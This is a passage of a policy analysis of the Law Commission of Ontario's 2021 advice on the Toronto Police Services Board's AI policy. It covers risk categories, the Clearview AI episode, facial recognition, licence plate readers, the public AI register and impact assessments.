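# The Law Commission of Ontario's submission on the Toronto Police Services Board's artificial intelligence policy

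## What the Law Commission was asked and how it answered

In a six-page letter of 22 September, the Law Commission of Ontario (2021) advised the Toronto Police Services Board on an early draft of a policy on police use of artificial intelligence (AI). The Commission wanted, among other things, a public list of the police's AI tools, written impact assessments, clear risk categories and independent monitoring. It also wanted the Board to develop these in public and without rushing. The policy the Board adopted five months later has most of these elements in some form, but leaves independent review largely to the Board's discretion.

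### Who decides and who advises

The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) is an independent law reform agency at Osgoode Hall Law School, part of York University in Toronto. It has no power to make rules. Its past reports, listed in its *Regulating AI* (2021), cover subjects as far from policing as defamation, class actions and small estates.

The Toronto Police Services Board (the Board) is the civilian body that sets policy for the Toronto Police Service (the Service). The Chief of Police runs the Service and must follow the Board's objectives, priorities and policies. The Board therefore addresses most clauses of its adopted policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2022), to the Chief, who must write the detailed procedures, assess each new tool and report back.

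The detail that the LCO hoped to see could therefore go into either the Board's policy or the Chief's procedure, so its absence from the policy does not necessarily mean that the Board refused it. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence Number 018* (2022), Vance Lockton, an adviser to Ontario's privacy commissioner, testified in May 2022 that the procedures could still supply anything important that the policy lacked. The Service published a draft procedure for comment on 24 November 2022, nine months after the Board's vote, according to the Toronto Police Service's *Artificial Intelligence* web page.

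### Clearview AI and the gap in the law

Clearview AI is an American company whose app takes a photograph of a face and looks for matches among pictures copied in bulk from social media and other websites. In early 2020 the company said it had three billion of these pictures. The FBI and the US Department of Homeland Security presented the app in October 2019 at a meeting in the Netherlands attended by Toronto officers who investigate child exploitation, and the officers had a free trial soon afterwards. The Toronto Police Service's *Clearview AI* (2020), a confidential internal review, reports that one of them showed the app to about 100 people at a case conference that December, and that registrations then jumped. In three and a half months, 115 officers ran searches and uploaded more than 2,827 images.

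Mark Saunders, then Chief, learned on 5 February 2020 that officers were using Clearview AI and ordered them to stop the same day. In January the Service had told a reporter that it did not use Clearview. A spokesperson explained in Global News' *Toronto Police Service confirms some members tested Clearview AI's controversial facial recognition* (2020) that the Service had based this denial on answers from only some parts of the force. The internal review found that nine officers had opened the app or loaded images after the stop order, apparently unaware of it. On 6 March the Chief's office banned all AI that the Board and the Service had not already approved.

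Ontario's privacy commissioner at the time, Brian Beamish, first heard of the trial on 5 February and questioned whether police could acceptably use Clearview in any circumstances. The federal commissioner, Daniel Therrien, told the Commons committee that he and his counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta had investigated the company and found that it was involved in mass surveillance.

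A week later, Colin Stairs, the Service's chief information officer, told the same committee that the Board had started the AI policy process "in response to Clearview" and that the Service had lacked a proper way of assessing new technology (*Evidence Number 020*, 2022). The Service had, however, carried out a privacy impact assessment before buying a different face-matching system in 2018, one that searches only its own arrest photos, and the Chief later reported on that system to the Board. But a free trial, unlike a purchase, needs no budget or contract. Under the adopted policy, the Chief must assess a new AI tool's risks before acquiring it, even if the Service pays nothing.

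The Board's own documents make a more general case and do not mention the episode. On its consultation page, the Toronto Police Services Board's *Use of New Artificial Intelligence Technology Policy*, the Board explained that no legislation in Ontario "fully regulates" AI and that there were no comprehensive guidelines either. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, Ontario's Human Rights Code and the privacy statutes already bound the Service, so "fully" is accurate. Therrien called the law on facial recognition a patchwork. The Board believed that its policy would be the first of its kind from any Canadian police board. When the police in London, Ontario, later brought in their own AI rules, there was still no provincial framework, and London borrowed from Toronto, York and Peel, according to Global News' *London police latest Ontario force to introduce artificial intelligence framework*.

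### From early draft to adopted policy

The Board's staff worked closely with Stairs's office to write the early draft. Before the public had seen anything, they also consulted the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC), the Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC), the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, the LCO and several academics. The IPC's staff sent comments on one version in June 2021, and the LCO's letter followed in September. The Board did not publish the early draft, and the LCO's letter is the best surviving description of it. The draft had four risk categories, from "extreme risk" to "low risk". It banned AI that results in mass surveillance and included some commitments to public disclosure, but had nothing on measures to reduce harm.

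The consultation draft, the Toronto Police Services Board's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2021), was dated 8 November, nearly seven weeks after the letter, and now had five risk categories. The Board received more than 40 submissions, including one from Clearview AI. It approved the policy on 28 February 2022 and amended it on 11 January 2024. The text on its website does not mark which passages date from the amendment, so a sentence that agrees with the LCO's advice may have been added in 2024.

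### The letter

Nye Thomas, the LCO's executive director, signed the letter and addressed it to Dubi Kanengisser, the Board's senior advisor on strategic analysis and governance. The LCO declined to comment on the draft's wording because it understood that the Board would soon release an updated text, and because it believed that many of the important provisions needed public debate among a wide range of people before anyone settled the language.

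The same belief underlies its first recommendation, that the Board and the Service commit themselves to "an appropriate process and timeframe" for the work. The LCO reported a strong consensus, among groups including technologists, operational staff and community representatives, that AI rules have to be made through a deliberative and multidisciplinary process. It also said that many agencies had introduced AI too quickly or without adequate governance. It did not say how long an appropriate timeframe would be. Sixteen weeks passed between the consultation draft and the vote, which is enough for a real consultation but not slow for what the Board believed was the first policy of its kind in the country.

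The rest of the advice comes under nine headings:

- Objectives, purpose and benefit: whoever proposes a tool explains why the police need it and how it would improve on current practice.
- Public engagement: the public and outside experts take part in the design, deployment and evaluation of AI systems.
- Disclosure and transparency: the Service keeps a public AI register and discloses the impact assessments of higher-risk systems.
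- Risk categories: the Board spells out the levels, the criteria, who assigns a tool to a level and what follows from it.
- Impact assessments: these are mandatory, detailed and transparent.
- Harm mitigation: the policy sets out protective measures for each level of risk.
- Data bias, accuracy, reliability and validity: the Board and the Service discuss publicly whether they will train systems on historic, biased data.
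- Legal compliance, human rights, due process and evidence: the Board commits the Service to the Charter, the Human Rights Code and privacy law, and prepares for AI-generated evidence in criminal trials.
- Independent monitoring and oversight: someone independent reviews higher-risk systems before deployment and regularly afterwards.

The LCO was firmer under some headings than others. It used the words "strongly recommends" only for the AI register and impact assessments. On risk categories, it mostly asked the Board questions. It agreed with the principle of banning mass surveillance, and asked which technologies the ban would cover and whether there would be exceptions. This makes it hard to judge the Board against the letter, because the Board could address a heading without doing very much under it.

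Much of the advice condenses three reports that the LCO had published in the previous year: *Regulating AI* (April 2021), *Legal Issues and Government AI Development* (March 2021), and an October 2020 study of the rise and fall of algorithms in American criminal justice. The cautionary examples come from the October 2020 study. American courts had adopted algorithmic risk assessments in bail and sentencing to score how likely an accused person was to miss a court date or offend again. Police forces had adopted predictive policing software, which uses past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. According to the LCO, many of these tools had since been withdrawn or cut back because of unresolved concerns about racialized policing data.

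Such data can mislead because police records show where officers have looked as well as where crime has occurred. In *The Toronto Police Services Board's Public Consultation*, Patricia Kosseim (2021), Beamish's successor at the IPC, explained how this affects systems fed with crime statistics or gunshot alerts. The system directs more police attention to certain neighbourhoods, the extra officers uncover more offences there than in places watched less closely, and marginalized communities come under still heavier scrutiny. This can happen even if no one intends to discriminate and the system holds no names. The LCO had no doubt that the same problem would arise in Canada once a police service proposed to train a high-risk system on historic, racialized data.

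The LCO also drew a lesson about procedure from the bail tools. It praised the Board for acting early and in public, and contrasted this with "other jurisdictions" where police had used AI without public knowledge or discussion. It did not add that Toronto officers had also used Clearview this way less than two years before.

### Why a match does not prove influence

The Board thanked the organizations it had consulted before the public phase and wrote that their input "is reflected in the draft", but it did not say whose advice had led to which clause. The Public Interest Advocacy Centre (PIAC) also understood that the Board had already worked feedback from the OHRC and the LCO into the consultation draft, but did not distinguish between their contributions. In its summary of the changes it made after the consultation, the Board listed fuller guiding principles, better definitions, improved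 risk categories, clearer guidance on consultation and stronger monitoring after deployment, without attributing any of them to a particular organization.

Several of those organizations wanted similar things. In its *Consultation on the Toronto Police Services Board's Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2021), dated the same day as the LCO's letter, the Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) called transparency and accountability critical to the success of new AI systems. Kosseim's submission of 20 December has 15 recommendations, including some on the risk framework, public disclosure and oversight. A group of legal and technology researchers, Hrick, Khoo and colleagues (2021), wrote five days earlier with the support of the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund (LEAF) and the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. They began with a more basic point than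 the LCO had, that nobody should treat police use of AI as inevitable.

These bodies also read each other's work. Kosseim asked the Board to publish more about each AI tool and cited the LCO's *Regulating AI* as a model, so an LCO idea could have reached the policy through the IPC. The LCO praised *To Surveil and Predict*, a 2020 report on algorithmic policing that Khoo had co-written, and the Board listed it among the resources it had found helpful.

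Two changes appeared in the seven weeks between the LCO's letter and the consultation draft. The first was a fifth risk category, which the LCO had not asked for. Stairs gave the Commons committee a practical reason for having more levels, which was that AI was being built into simple, uncontroversial products. The LCO is more likely to have influenced the second change, on harm mitigation. It had pointed out that the early draft did not address mitigation, and wanted the policy to identify the measures "attendant to each level of risk". In the consultation draft, the Board told the Chief to establish "the harm mitigation measures required for each level of risk". The wording is close enough to suggest that the drafter worked from the letter, but the OHRC's advice arrived on the same day, and the Board was also drawing on the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the LCO had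 cited as a good example of identifying mitigation measures by risk level.

The first recommendation is harder to trace. The consultation draft required the Chief to develop the AI procedures in consultation with "experts and stakeholders". The adopted policy lists the IPC, the Ministry of the Attorney General, the Anti-Racism Directorate, stakeholders, independent experts in human rights, law and technology, and affected communities, but not the LCO. The LCO had recommended this multidisciplinary process in September. But in December, after seeing the consultation draft, Kosseim had also asked the Service to involve the IPC in writing its procedures and to bring members of affected communities into the design of the risk ratings.

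## Risk categories and prohibited uses

The Law Commission of Ontario asked the Board what the risk categories are, what criteria place a tool in one of them, who makes that decision, and what follows from it. A tool's category determines whether the police may use it at all and whether anyone outside the Service has to agree first.

### The five categories

In the adopted policy, the Toronto Police Services Board set out five levels of risk for new AI tools.

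| Category | Main criteria | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | No qualified person checks the output before anyone acts on it; mass surveillance; predicting who will offend; street-check data; data from an illegal or unknown source; slowing an operator's reactions where lives are at stake; likely harm that safeguards do not remove | Ban |
| High | Linking biometrics such as faces to personal information; helping to identify people for arrest, detention or questioning; suggesting where police resources should go; poor, biased or unexamined data; behaviour that nobody can fully explain | Board approval before purchase or use; review at least every two years |
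| Moderate | The person checking the output may have trouble spotting bias or errors; training on the Service's own data | Board approval before purchase or use; review at least every five years |
| Low | None of the above, and the tool helps with administrative decisions about members of the public | Notice to the Board, with reasons for the rating |
| Minimal | Everything else | No report |

Similar rules apply to tools that the Service was using before the Board adopted the policy. The Chief must stop using a tool as soon as anyone identifies it as Extreme risk. For a High or Moderate risk tool, the Chief must give the Board a plan to pause it within three months, assess the harm and seek approval to continue.

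The Chief also assigns the categories. If the Chief rates a tool High or Moderate, the Board sees the reasoning and can ask for an independent review before it votes. If the Chief rates it Low, the Board learns of the decision only after it is made, and if the Chief rates it Minimal, the Service doesn't have to tell the Board. The Service therefore rates its own tools and has less work to do when it rates them lower. The Board provided one check on these ratings. Members of the public can raise concerns through its website, and if the Board's executive director thinks the Service has probably rated a tool too low, the director must tell the Board at the earliest opportunity.

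The criteria mix harms, flaws in data, weaknesses in human oversight, and particular uses. Kosseim had objected to this in the consultation draft. She wrote that the Board had illustrated its levels with examples instead of defining them, which would make it hard to compare two products intended for the same job. She wanted categories based on the type, severity and likelihood of harm. PIAC also called the criteria imprecise and thought the Board had placed some of them too low. In the adopted policy, the Board added that the categories are "based on their potential to cause harm" but kept the examples.

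### What the Board changed after the consultation

The Toronto Police Services Board's consultation draft banned mass surveillance but defined it as "indiscriminate covert monitoring" of a population or a significant part of one. Thomasen, Dunn and Robertson (2021), in *Submission to the Toronto Police Services Board's Use of New Artificial Intelligence*, the letter that LEAF and the Citizen Lab supported, pointed out that this would let police watch an entire population openly, or watch it secretly if they were selective. Kosseim also worried about open mass surveillance. The Board deleted "indiscriminate" and "covert" and extended the ban to the analysis of indiscriminately collected data, which would cover a case like Clearview AI's, where a company collected the data. It did not adopt Thomasen and colleagues' proposal to treat mass collection as an extreme risk in itself, whether or not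 anyone analyses the results.

The Board only partly answered the LCO's questions about the scope of this ban. It made no exceptions, but did not name any technologies or explain how many people make up "a significant component of a population". It also did not hold the separate public discussion of "red line" technologies that the LCO had wanted, unless the general consultation counts as one.

For comparison, the LCO had cited the European Commission's 2021 proposal to ban police from identifying people remotely in public places in real time, for instance with live facial recognition on street cameras. The proposal included exceptions for finding missing children, preventing imminent terrorist threats and pursuing suspects in serious crimes. The EU kept amended versions of the ban and exceptions in Article 5 of its 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act. That article also bans tools that predict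 whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Toronto's wording is stricter on both points because it has no exceptions for serious crime and omits the word "solely". However, the EU's rules are legislation, while the Board can amend its policy at a regular meeting.

The Board added the ban on predicting who will offend or reoffend after the consultation draft. The ban rules out risk scores like those American courts had used in bail and sentencing, which were the LCO's main cautionary example. The Board also added a ban on using data from street checks, often called carding, in which officers stop people and record their personal details. This covers contact records the Service already held and those it collects under the Board's current rules.

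The Board raised tools that suggest how to allocate resources from Moderate to High. It also added the criterion about identifying people for arrest, detention or questioning. Under another change, a Moderate tool becomes High if it has not been independently validated. Thomasen and colleagues had asked for a broader rule that would rate any unvalidated tool that might affect human rights as High or Extreme. The adopted rule does not apply to tools that the Service rates Low.

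In the consultation draft, the Low category covered tools that help with "decisions" about members of the public. The Board changed this to "administrative decisions". Probably unintentionally, this moved tools that help officers with operational decisions, and meet none of the criteria for the higher categories, from Low to Minimal. The Chief does not have to tell the Board about Minimal tools or put them on the public list.

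Most of these changes date from 2022, not from the 2024 amendment. Lorinc's *Trying to police the way cops use AI-based investigation tools*, written the month after the Board's vote, already described the bans on predicting offending and on indiscriminately collected data. Kosseim quoted the criterion about arrest and questioning in the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Update on the Implementation of the Board's Policy on Use of Artificial* (2024), a letter she sent the day before the amendment. The street-check ban and the move of resource allocation to High very likely date from 2022 as well, although the evidence is indirect. The Board mentioned only a change to the definition of AI when it announced the meeting at which it amended the policy.

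### Data from past policing

The LCO asked about training AI on historic, biased data. The Board excluded street-check data altogether, but its answer was less definite for the rest of the Service's records. Training on "existing Service data" makes a tool Moderate risk, so the Board can approve it.

Kate Robertson, a criminal and human rights lawyer and one of Thomasen's co-authors, thought this too lenient. She told Lorinc that reusing police data to train AI is "a very high-risk and controversial use of technology in policing". She and her co-authors had asked the Board to put tools in the Extreme category if they draw inferences from historic police data and so lead to more policing somewhere. They reasoned that such tools repeat past over-policing even if their predictions are accurate. The Board partly met this request by moving tools that suggest where to send police from Moderate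 to High.

Robertson thought the policy seemed to ban the commercial predictive policing software that had been popular in cities like Los Angeles. The policy clearly bans software that forecasts who will offend, but it is less clear whether it bans software that forecasts where crimes will happen, because the Board's separate criterion for allocating police resources only puts a tool in the High risk category.

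The two criteria for police data also overlap. A tool is Moderate if it learned from the Service's data, but High if its data are known or thought to be biased. In December 2023, after an inquiry into anti-Black racism in the Service, the OHRC reported that Toronto police charged Black people at a disproportionately high rate and that these cases were less likely to end in conviction. Given those findings, a tool trained on the Service's charge records seems to belong in the High category. The Board would have to approve the tool under either rating, but a High rating also requires the Chief to consult the public after deployment, monitor the tool for two years instead of one, and review it more often.

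### Whether to ban facial recognition

The Board gives facial recognition as an example of a High risk technology. The Board's critics wanted something closer to a ban. Thomasen and colleagues noted that the technology is less accurate on Black faces and had already led to wrongful arrests. They did not think better accuracy would solve the problem, because an accurate system also lets police watch more people, including those the police already watch too closely. They proposed an immediate moratorium on any algorithmic policing tool that the police had not shown to be reliable, necessary and proportionate.

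Another argument concerns the booking photos that the Service's face-matching system searches. Police take these photos at arrest, before any court has ruled on the charges. The Service had about 1.5 million of them in May 2019. Ontario's courts and prosecutors stayed or withdrew 68% of charges in 2018–19, and Kosseim considered it conceivable that tens or even hundreds of thousands of the photos showed people with no conviction and no outstanding charge. In March 2022, Cynthia Khoo told a Commons committee that facial recognition built on such records could make past injustice permanent (House of Commons of Canada, 2022). She called for a judicial inquiry into police reuse of mugshots and other mass datasets.

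Law360 Canada reported that the committee later recommended a national pause on facial recognition, especially by police, until Canada has adequate legislation. In April 2022, before that recommendation, Stairs said that the Toronto Police Service was not planning a moratorium, according to The Wire Report's *Toronto Police Service, RCMP disagree with moratorium on facial recognition technology* (2022).

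The case for allowing facial recognition rests on limits to its use, which Stairs described in Ricochet Media's *Toronto police move to upgrade facial recognition technology raising concerns*. The Service runs about 4,000 searches a year, does not use the technology for live surveillance, and searches only for people who are already the subject of a criminal investigation. A human analyst must approve any lead before an investigator receives it. Stairs considers this no different in principle from an officer looking through mugshots.

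Critics doubt that the limits will hold. Thomasen told Ricochet Media that once police have a technology, they tend to find new uses for it. In a 2023 request to vendors, the Service described a database of unsolved cases that would keep comparing old suspect images with new booking photos, without an officer starting each search. Stairs replied that the fingerprint system already does this and that an analyst would still check the results. When the Service later sought bids for a new system, it gave high weight to matching people in masks, hats and hoods. Anaïs Bussières McNicoll of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association feared that police would use facial recognition to monitor protests and that people would then stop attending.

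The Board already bans several forms of facial recognition under other headings. Live face-matching across a city's cameras would be mass surveillance, and a Clearview-style search would use pictures collected indiscriminately and probably illegally. The dispute is therefore mainly about comparing a suspect's image with the police's own photos. The Board rated this use High risk, so the Chief must explain the operational need, provide evidence that the system is accurate, examine its effects on groups protected by the Human Rights Code and show that the benefits outweigh the risks. This is a reasonable alternative to a ban if the Board is prepared to refuse approval. However, it does not answer the objection about the photos, because a more accurate system would search the same collection.

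### The licence plate readers

The Chief has to make this case to the Board only if the Toronto Police Service rates a tool High or Moderate. An automated licence plate reader is a camera with software that reads plate numbers and compares them with a "hotlist". If one matches, the system alerts the officer, who checks the result and decides what to do. The Service has a Genetec system for parking enforcement and an Axon system for patrol cars, and rates both Low on its public list.

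In the letter of 10 January 2024, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario disputed these ratings and those of two other tools, the Service's fingerprint identification system and BriefCam, which scans long video recordings for particular objects or licence plates. Kosseim argued that all four could help to identify people "for the purpose of their arrest, detention or questioning", which is one of the Board's criteria for High. The fingerprint system also appeared to meet the biometrics criterion.

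The IPC had the stronger argument. The Service's description of the patrol car system mentions only stolen vehicles, missing persons and AMBER alerts, which are public appeals about abducted children. But Toronto Newswire's *Hi tech cameras to scan license plates being used by police* (2024) reports that the Chief, Myron Demkiw, said in March 2024 that the cameras would also detect plates linked to people with outstanding Canada-wide warrants. An alert about a warrant helps an officer find and arrest someone. The Toronto Police Service's *TPS Service Fleet Now Fully Equipped with Automatic Licence Plate Recognition (ALPR)* (2024), a news release from May, added criminal investigations to the reasons for an alert.

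The criterion covers any tool that "could be used to assist" in identifying someone, so it is easy to meet even if, as the Service might argue, the camera identifies a car and not its driver. Having an officer confirm every match does not justify a Low rating either, because the Board bans any AI tool without a human check. The Low category also requires decisions to be "administrative", which stopping a wanted driver probably is not. The label better fits the Service's newest entry, an automated phone line that directs non-emergency callers to the right place.

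The readers also show the gap in the ban on mass surveillance. Each one can scan thousands of plates an hour, and by May 2024 the Service had fitted them to its fleet of 560 vehicles. Together they check the plates of a large share of the city's drivers, almost none of whom the police are looking for. The Service does not keep reads that don't match the hotlist, which is a good reason not to call this mass surveillance, but the Board's definition does not mention retention. The LCO's question about the definition's scope therefore affects technology the police already use.

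Kosseim asked the Board to have the Service either re-rate the four tools as High or evaluate them again. The Board met the next day and amended the definition of AI, but in June 2026 the Service still listed all four tools as Low. It also still described the patrol car readers as being in a "Pilot Phase", two years after announcing that the whole fleet had them.

### A narrower definition of AI

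A tool needs a risk category only if the Board counts it as AI. In the consultation draft, the Board counted anything that required a privacy impact assessment, whether or not it used AI in the ordinary sense. Kosseim criticized this in 2021 because it could cover a wide range of other products, and asked for a short definition in plain language. The Board kept the clause until January 2024. In its news release *Police Board to hold Hybrid Public meeting on January 11, 2024*, the Board said that the Service had finished looking for AI among its tools and had found no relevant ones under the broad definition that the core definition missed, so dropping the clause would save unnecessary work.

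Kosseim did not ask the Board to keep the clause, but she was concerned that software with no AI today might later acquire it in an update, possibly without its users knowing. She therefore recommended that the Service regularly recheck all technology that affects privacy, and document how it decides that something is not AI. The Board's definition of "new AI technology" already included existing products to which someone had added AI, but applying it depended on someone at the Service noticing the addition.

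The Toronto Auditor General's *Audit of the Toronto Police Services Information Technology Governance* (2026) suggests that they may not. The auditor found that vendors were adding AI features to their software, which made access harder to control. The Service had few technical means of blocking unauthorized AI tools and did not actively monitor their use. Mandatory training on responsible use was still under development. The Service replied that technical controls alone could not realistically prevent the use of internet-based AI, and estimated that it would carry out the recommendations on controls and training by the end of 2028.

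The auditor also wanted the Board to extend the policy beyond policing to office uses of AI, and to review it more often than every three years. The Board promised a review by the end of 2027, nearly four years after it last amended the policy.

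## Public disclosure and impact assessment

In its letter, the Law Commission of Ontario distinguished between disclosing that the police have an AI system and disclosing what is in it. It said the Service should keep a public AI register to disclose which systems it has. The Commission thought deciding what to disclose about each system was harder, "especially in policing", and recommended starting with the impact assessments of higher-risk tools.

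### How an AI register works

An AI register is a website where a public body lists and describes its AI systems. In *Regulating AI*, the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) said the best-known model was the one Amsterdam and Helsinki developed together. Visitors to Helsinki's register can read a short overview of a system, look up the details and send feedback. Ontario's government had a smaller catalogue, which listed eight tools in March 2021. One was an online questionnaire that told people whether they could safely enter a courthouse during the pandemic. The government described the questionnaire's purpose, reach, potential impacts and technical design. The LCO considered the catalogue a good start but wanted a legal duty to disclose.

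For systems that significantly affect people, the LCO wanted governments to publish much more, including the training data, the factors a tool uses and their weights, the thresholds for its labels, and validation results. Outsiders could then check a tool, for example by looking at the weights to see whether a risk score depends mostly on past arrests. The LCO acknowledged that many officials feared people would use such information to game the systems, and that governments may have little need to disclose anything about systems that do not affect anyone's rights.

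### The Service's public list

Section 17 of the adopted policy requires the Chief to post an up-to-date list of all High, Moderate and Low risk AI tools in use. Kosseim wrote that the list in the consultation draft would function as an AI register, so the Board in effect adopted the register that the LCO had strongly recommended, though the policy does not use that name.

In the consultation draft, the Toronto Police Services Board gave the Chief until December 2024 to post the list. In the current text, the deadline is "immediately", and the December 2024 date applies to the Chief's review of AI that the Service already used. The list came out at the Board's meeting of 11 January 2024. It was nearly two years late if the Board wrote "immediately" in 2022, but on time if it added the word at the January meeting.

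After the consultation, the Board also added to the list a field for all the Chief's reports to the Board about a High or Moderate risk tool. Kosseim had asked the Board to publish impact assessments, or at least summaries with the risk rating, the kinds of risk and the planned safeguards, and had cited the LCO's letter in support. This is probably the best example of an LCO proposal that could have entered the policy through the IPC.

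The Toronto Police Service lists one High risk tool, no Moderate risk tools and five Low risk tools. The High risk tool is its face-matching system, NeoFace Reveal, which is therefore the only tool for which the Service has to fill in every field.

| What section 17 requires | What the Service published |
|---|---|
| Name and manufacturer | NeoFace Reveal, by NEC |
| Purpose | Comparing a suspect's image with booking photos |
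| How the Service uses it | The software suggests possible matches, an analyst examines them, and the investigator reviews any that the analyst passes on |
| Information collected | "None" |
| Who can use it, or in what circumstances | Two facial recognition analysts in the Forensic Identification Services Unit |
| All reports to the Board | No reports |

The answer "None" is correct only in the sense that cameras and booking officers collect the images before the software compares them. It leaves out how many people are in the database and how long their photos stay there. The missing reports are a clearer failure, because the Board required the Chief to report on any High risk tool the Service was already using, so there should be at least one report to post.

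The Service also listed its steps to reduce risk, which section 17 does not require. One is to match people by image alone, without other data, "to reduce bias". That would prevent bias from other police records, but not from the face-matching itself, which can be less accurate for Black people. Error rates for different groups would be more useful, but the Service gives no accuracy figures.

The Toronto Police Service's descriptions of its Low risk tools are longer than the Toronto Police Services Board requires, but they don't include the manufacturer of the fingerprint system or the reasons the Service rated the tools Low. The Board had promised on its consultation page that the public would learn the reasons for the ratings, but its policy only requires the Chief to give them to the Board. A tool's rating also affects how much the public can find out about it. If the Service re-rated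 its licence plate readers as High risk, for example, it would have to publish what information they collect, who uses them and any reports to the Board.

People worried about a tool can write to the Toronto Police Services Board through its web form, *Concerns pertaining to Artificial Intelligence technologies used by the Service*. The form resembles the feedback function in Helsinki, but it is of little use for tools the public doesn't know about.

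### What the police can keep secret

The LCO accepted that there may be "legitimate operational reasons" to keep aspects of a policing system confidential, but it wanted decisions about what to withhold to be deliberate, public and multidisciplinary.

The Board's rules are close to this. The Service must make its use of AI public "to the greatest degree possible" if the AI may affect decisions about members of the public. If full disclosure would endanger an investigative technique, the Service must still try to publish enough to assure people that the tool is reliable and its use is justified. The Board considers the Chief's reports in public meetings, with only the legally confidential parts in a separate attachment.

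In its November 2022 draft procedure, the Service proposed much broader exceptions. The draft would have let it leave a product and its vendor off the public list if the product was "covert in nature", and omit details that might affect economic, intellectual property or other interests. Saulnier and Konikoff (2022), in *Toronto Police Service Seeks Input on Artificial Intelligence Procedures*, agreed that full transparency can ruin some tactics, including some used against organized crime, and endanger officers and the public. But they pointed out that Canadian scandals over police technology had involved tools that police used covertly, such as Clearview AI and IMSI catchers, which imitate cell towers to identify nearby phones. They asked the Service to state its specific reasons for leaving a tool off the list and how it would decide, and suggested that people from outside the Service,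 perhaps Board members, take part in the decision.

The exception for intellectual property raises a problem the LCO had discussed in *Regulating AI*. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court refused to order disclosure of COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool that a judge had partly relied on in sentencing a man to six years in prison. The LCO concluded that trade secrets should not shield government AI from public accountability. *Feedback on Artificial Intelligence Procedures*, a group of academics' comments on the Toronto draft, proposed that the Service count a vendor's demand for secrecy heavily against its product.

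The exception for covert products is the more serious of the two because it would let the Service hide that a tool exists. The LCO had conceded only that "aspects" of a system might stay confidential. The exception also seems to conflict with section 17, where the Board asks for a list of "all" AI tools above Minimal risk, though the Service could cite the Board's broader allowance for investigative techniques.

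It is unclear whether the exception survived. The Toronto Police Service (2026) includes "Artificial Intelligence Technology", dated 25 June 2024, in its February 2026 list of procedures, but the list gives only titles and dates. The Service's AI web page still describes the procedure as under development. The Service does not appear to have published the final text or the detailed risk assessment tool, although the Board requires it to post both. Without the procedure, nobody outside the Service can be sure that the list of tools is complete.

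### How impact assessments work

The Law Commission of Ontario used the federal government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment as its main Canadian example. Before automating a decision, officials answer about 60 questions, including whether the people affected are particularly vulnerable, whether the impact is reversible, who collected the data and whether a human can override the system. The answers produce an impact level from I to IV, which determines the requirements for peer review, notice, explanations, staff training and human intervention. The government then publishes the completed assessment.

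In *Regulating AI*, the LCO contrasted the federal model with a European expert group's voluntary checklist, which organizations could use as they saw fit. It therefore told the Board that assessments should be "mandatory, detailed, and transparent". It also thought the federal model should include more information about a system's objectives, its compliance with the Charter and human rights law, its data practices, the public's part in its development, and how someone can challenge a decision.

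The Board's policy divides impact assessment among three requirements and has no single document called an AI impact assessment. The Chief must assess the risk of every new tool, carry out a risk and privacy analysis that depends on the tool's risk level, and, for High and Moderate tools, submit a 16-item report under section 7. Together, these mandatory requirements cover most of what the LCO wanted. The section 7 report is detailed and mostly public.

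The report begins with the tool's purpose, where the Chief must explain the operational need and how the tool "will improve on current practices or operations". The LCO had asked, "How will the tool improve on current practices?" The consultation draft already had almost the same words, but the early draft may have had them too, in which case the LCO was repeating the Board's language.

The Board made the report more demanding after the consultation. It had asked for a plan to mitigate risks without saying which ones. It now wants the plan to address biased policing, privacy invasions, chilling effects on free expression, unauthorized access to information, and biased training data. The Chief must also arrange audits and notify the IPC or another authority of significant privacy breaches and harmful malfunctions. The Board added an evaluation of the vendor and the source of the training data.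 The LCO had asked for extensive disclosure of training data because of the history of racialized data in criminal justice. Naming the source is a useful start, but it does not show what the data contain or how the tool weighs them.

The report does not have to explain how someone can challenge a decision that a tool influenced. People can complain about a tool to the Board or about an officer to the police complaints body, but neither complaint is an appeal against the decision.

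The Service's draft procedure included an "Artificial Intelligence Assessment", which would describe a tool's function, data, security, biases and limitations, and the results of any tests. *Feedback on Artificial Intelligence Procedures*, written by a group of academics, objected that this assessment came too late. The Service would do it only after deciding whether the tool was "sensitive", meaning that it could affect rights, privacy, marginalization or discrimination. But the Service would need information about the tool's data and biases to make that decision. The paper proposed starting the assessment at the first screening and updating it after testing and consultation. The objection is strong, and the federal model largely avoids the problem because officials' answers to the questionnaire produce the rating.

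In November 2024, the LCO and the OHRC released their own tool, the Human Rights AI Impact Assessment. Organizations can use it to assess whether an AI system may discriminate under Ontario human rights law, and then to plan how to reduce the harm. Its use is voluntary, including for the Service.

### Safeguards for each level of risk

The LCO wanted the policy itself to set out the safeguards for each risk level. The policy includes the Board's rules on approval, monitoring and periodic review, but the Board left the other measures to the Chief's procedure. It gave only training and contingency planning as examples of those measures. Because the Service has not published the procedure, the public cannot compare the safeguards for a High risk tool with those for a Moderate one.

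The Toronto Auditor General found that the Service had launched IT systems before completing, or at least documenting, the recommendations in their privacy impact assessments. Some of these recommendations were basic, such as setting retention periods for redacted video evidence, assessing security threats and training staff to handle personal information. Nobody was responsible for the unfinished tasks, and the Service had no way to delay a launch until it had dealt with the risks or formally accepted them. The auditor examined IT projects in general, so the findings do not show that the Service neglected safeguards for a particular AI tool, but the Board relies on the same kind of assessment for AI. The auditor recommended that the Board be told about any high privacy risks that remain when a system goes live.

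### Public engagement

The LCO asked the Board to make public engagement a key principle and to involve people in the design, deployment and evaluation of AI systems. The adopted policy includes "Meaningful Engagement" among its nine guiding principles. The section 7 report must include feedback from the general public, affected communities and independent experts, among others, whereas the consultation draft only required the Chief to report on consultations "as appropriate" to the risks. The public also has a part in evaluating High risk tools, through the consultation after deployment.

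The Board was less ambitious in section 8, which requires a public engagement strategy for new tools that collect data about members of the public or help with decisions about them. The strategy's stated aim is to "transparently inform the public", which the Service could do without consulting them.

The Service held a one-month online consultation on its draft procedure, which ended on 23 December 2022. It posted six responses, far fewer than the Board had received on the policy. The academics asked for more time and a discussion with experts, and noted that written submissions favour people with the time and ability to write them.

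### Evidence in criminal cases

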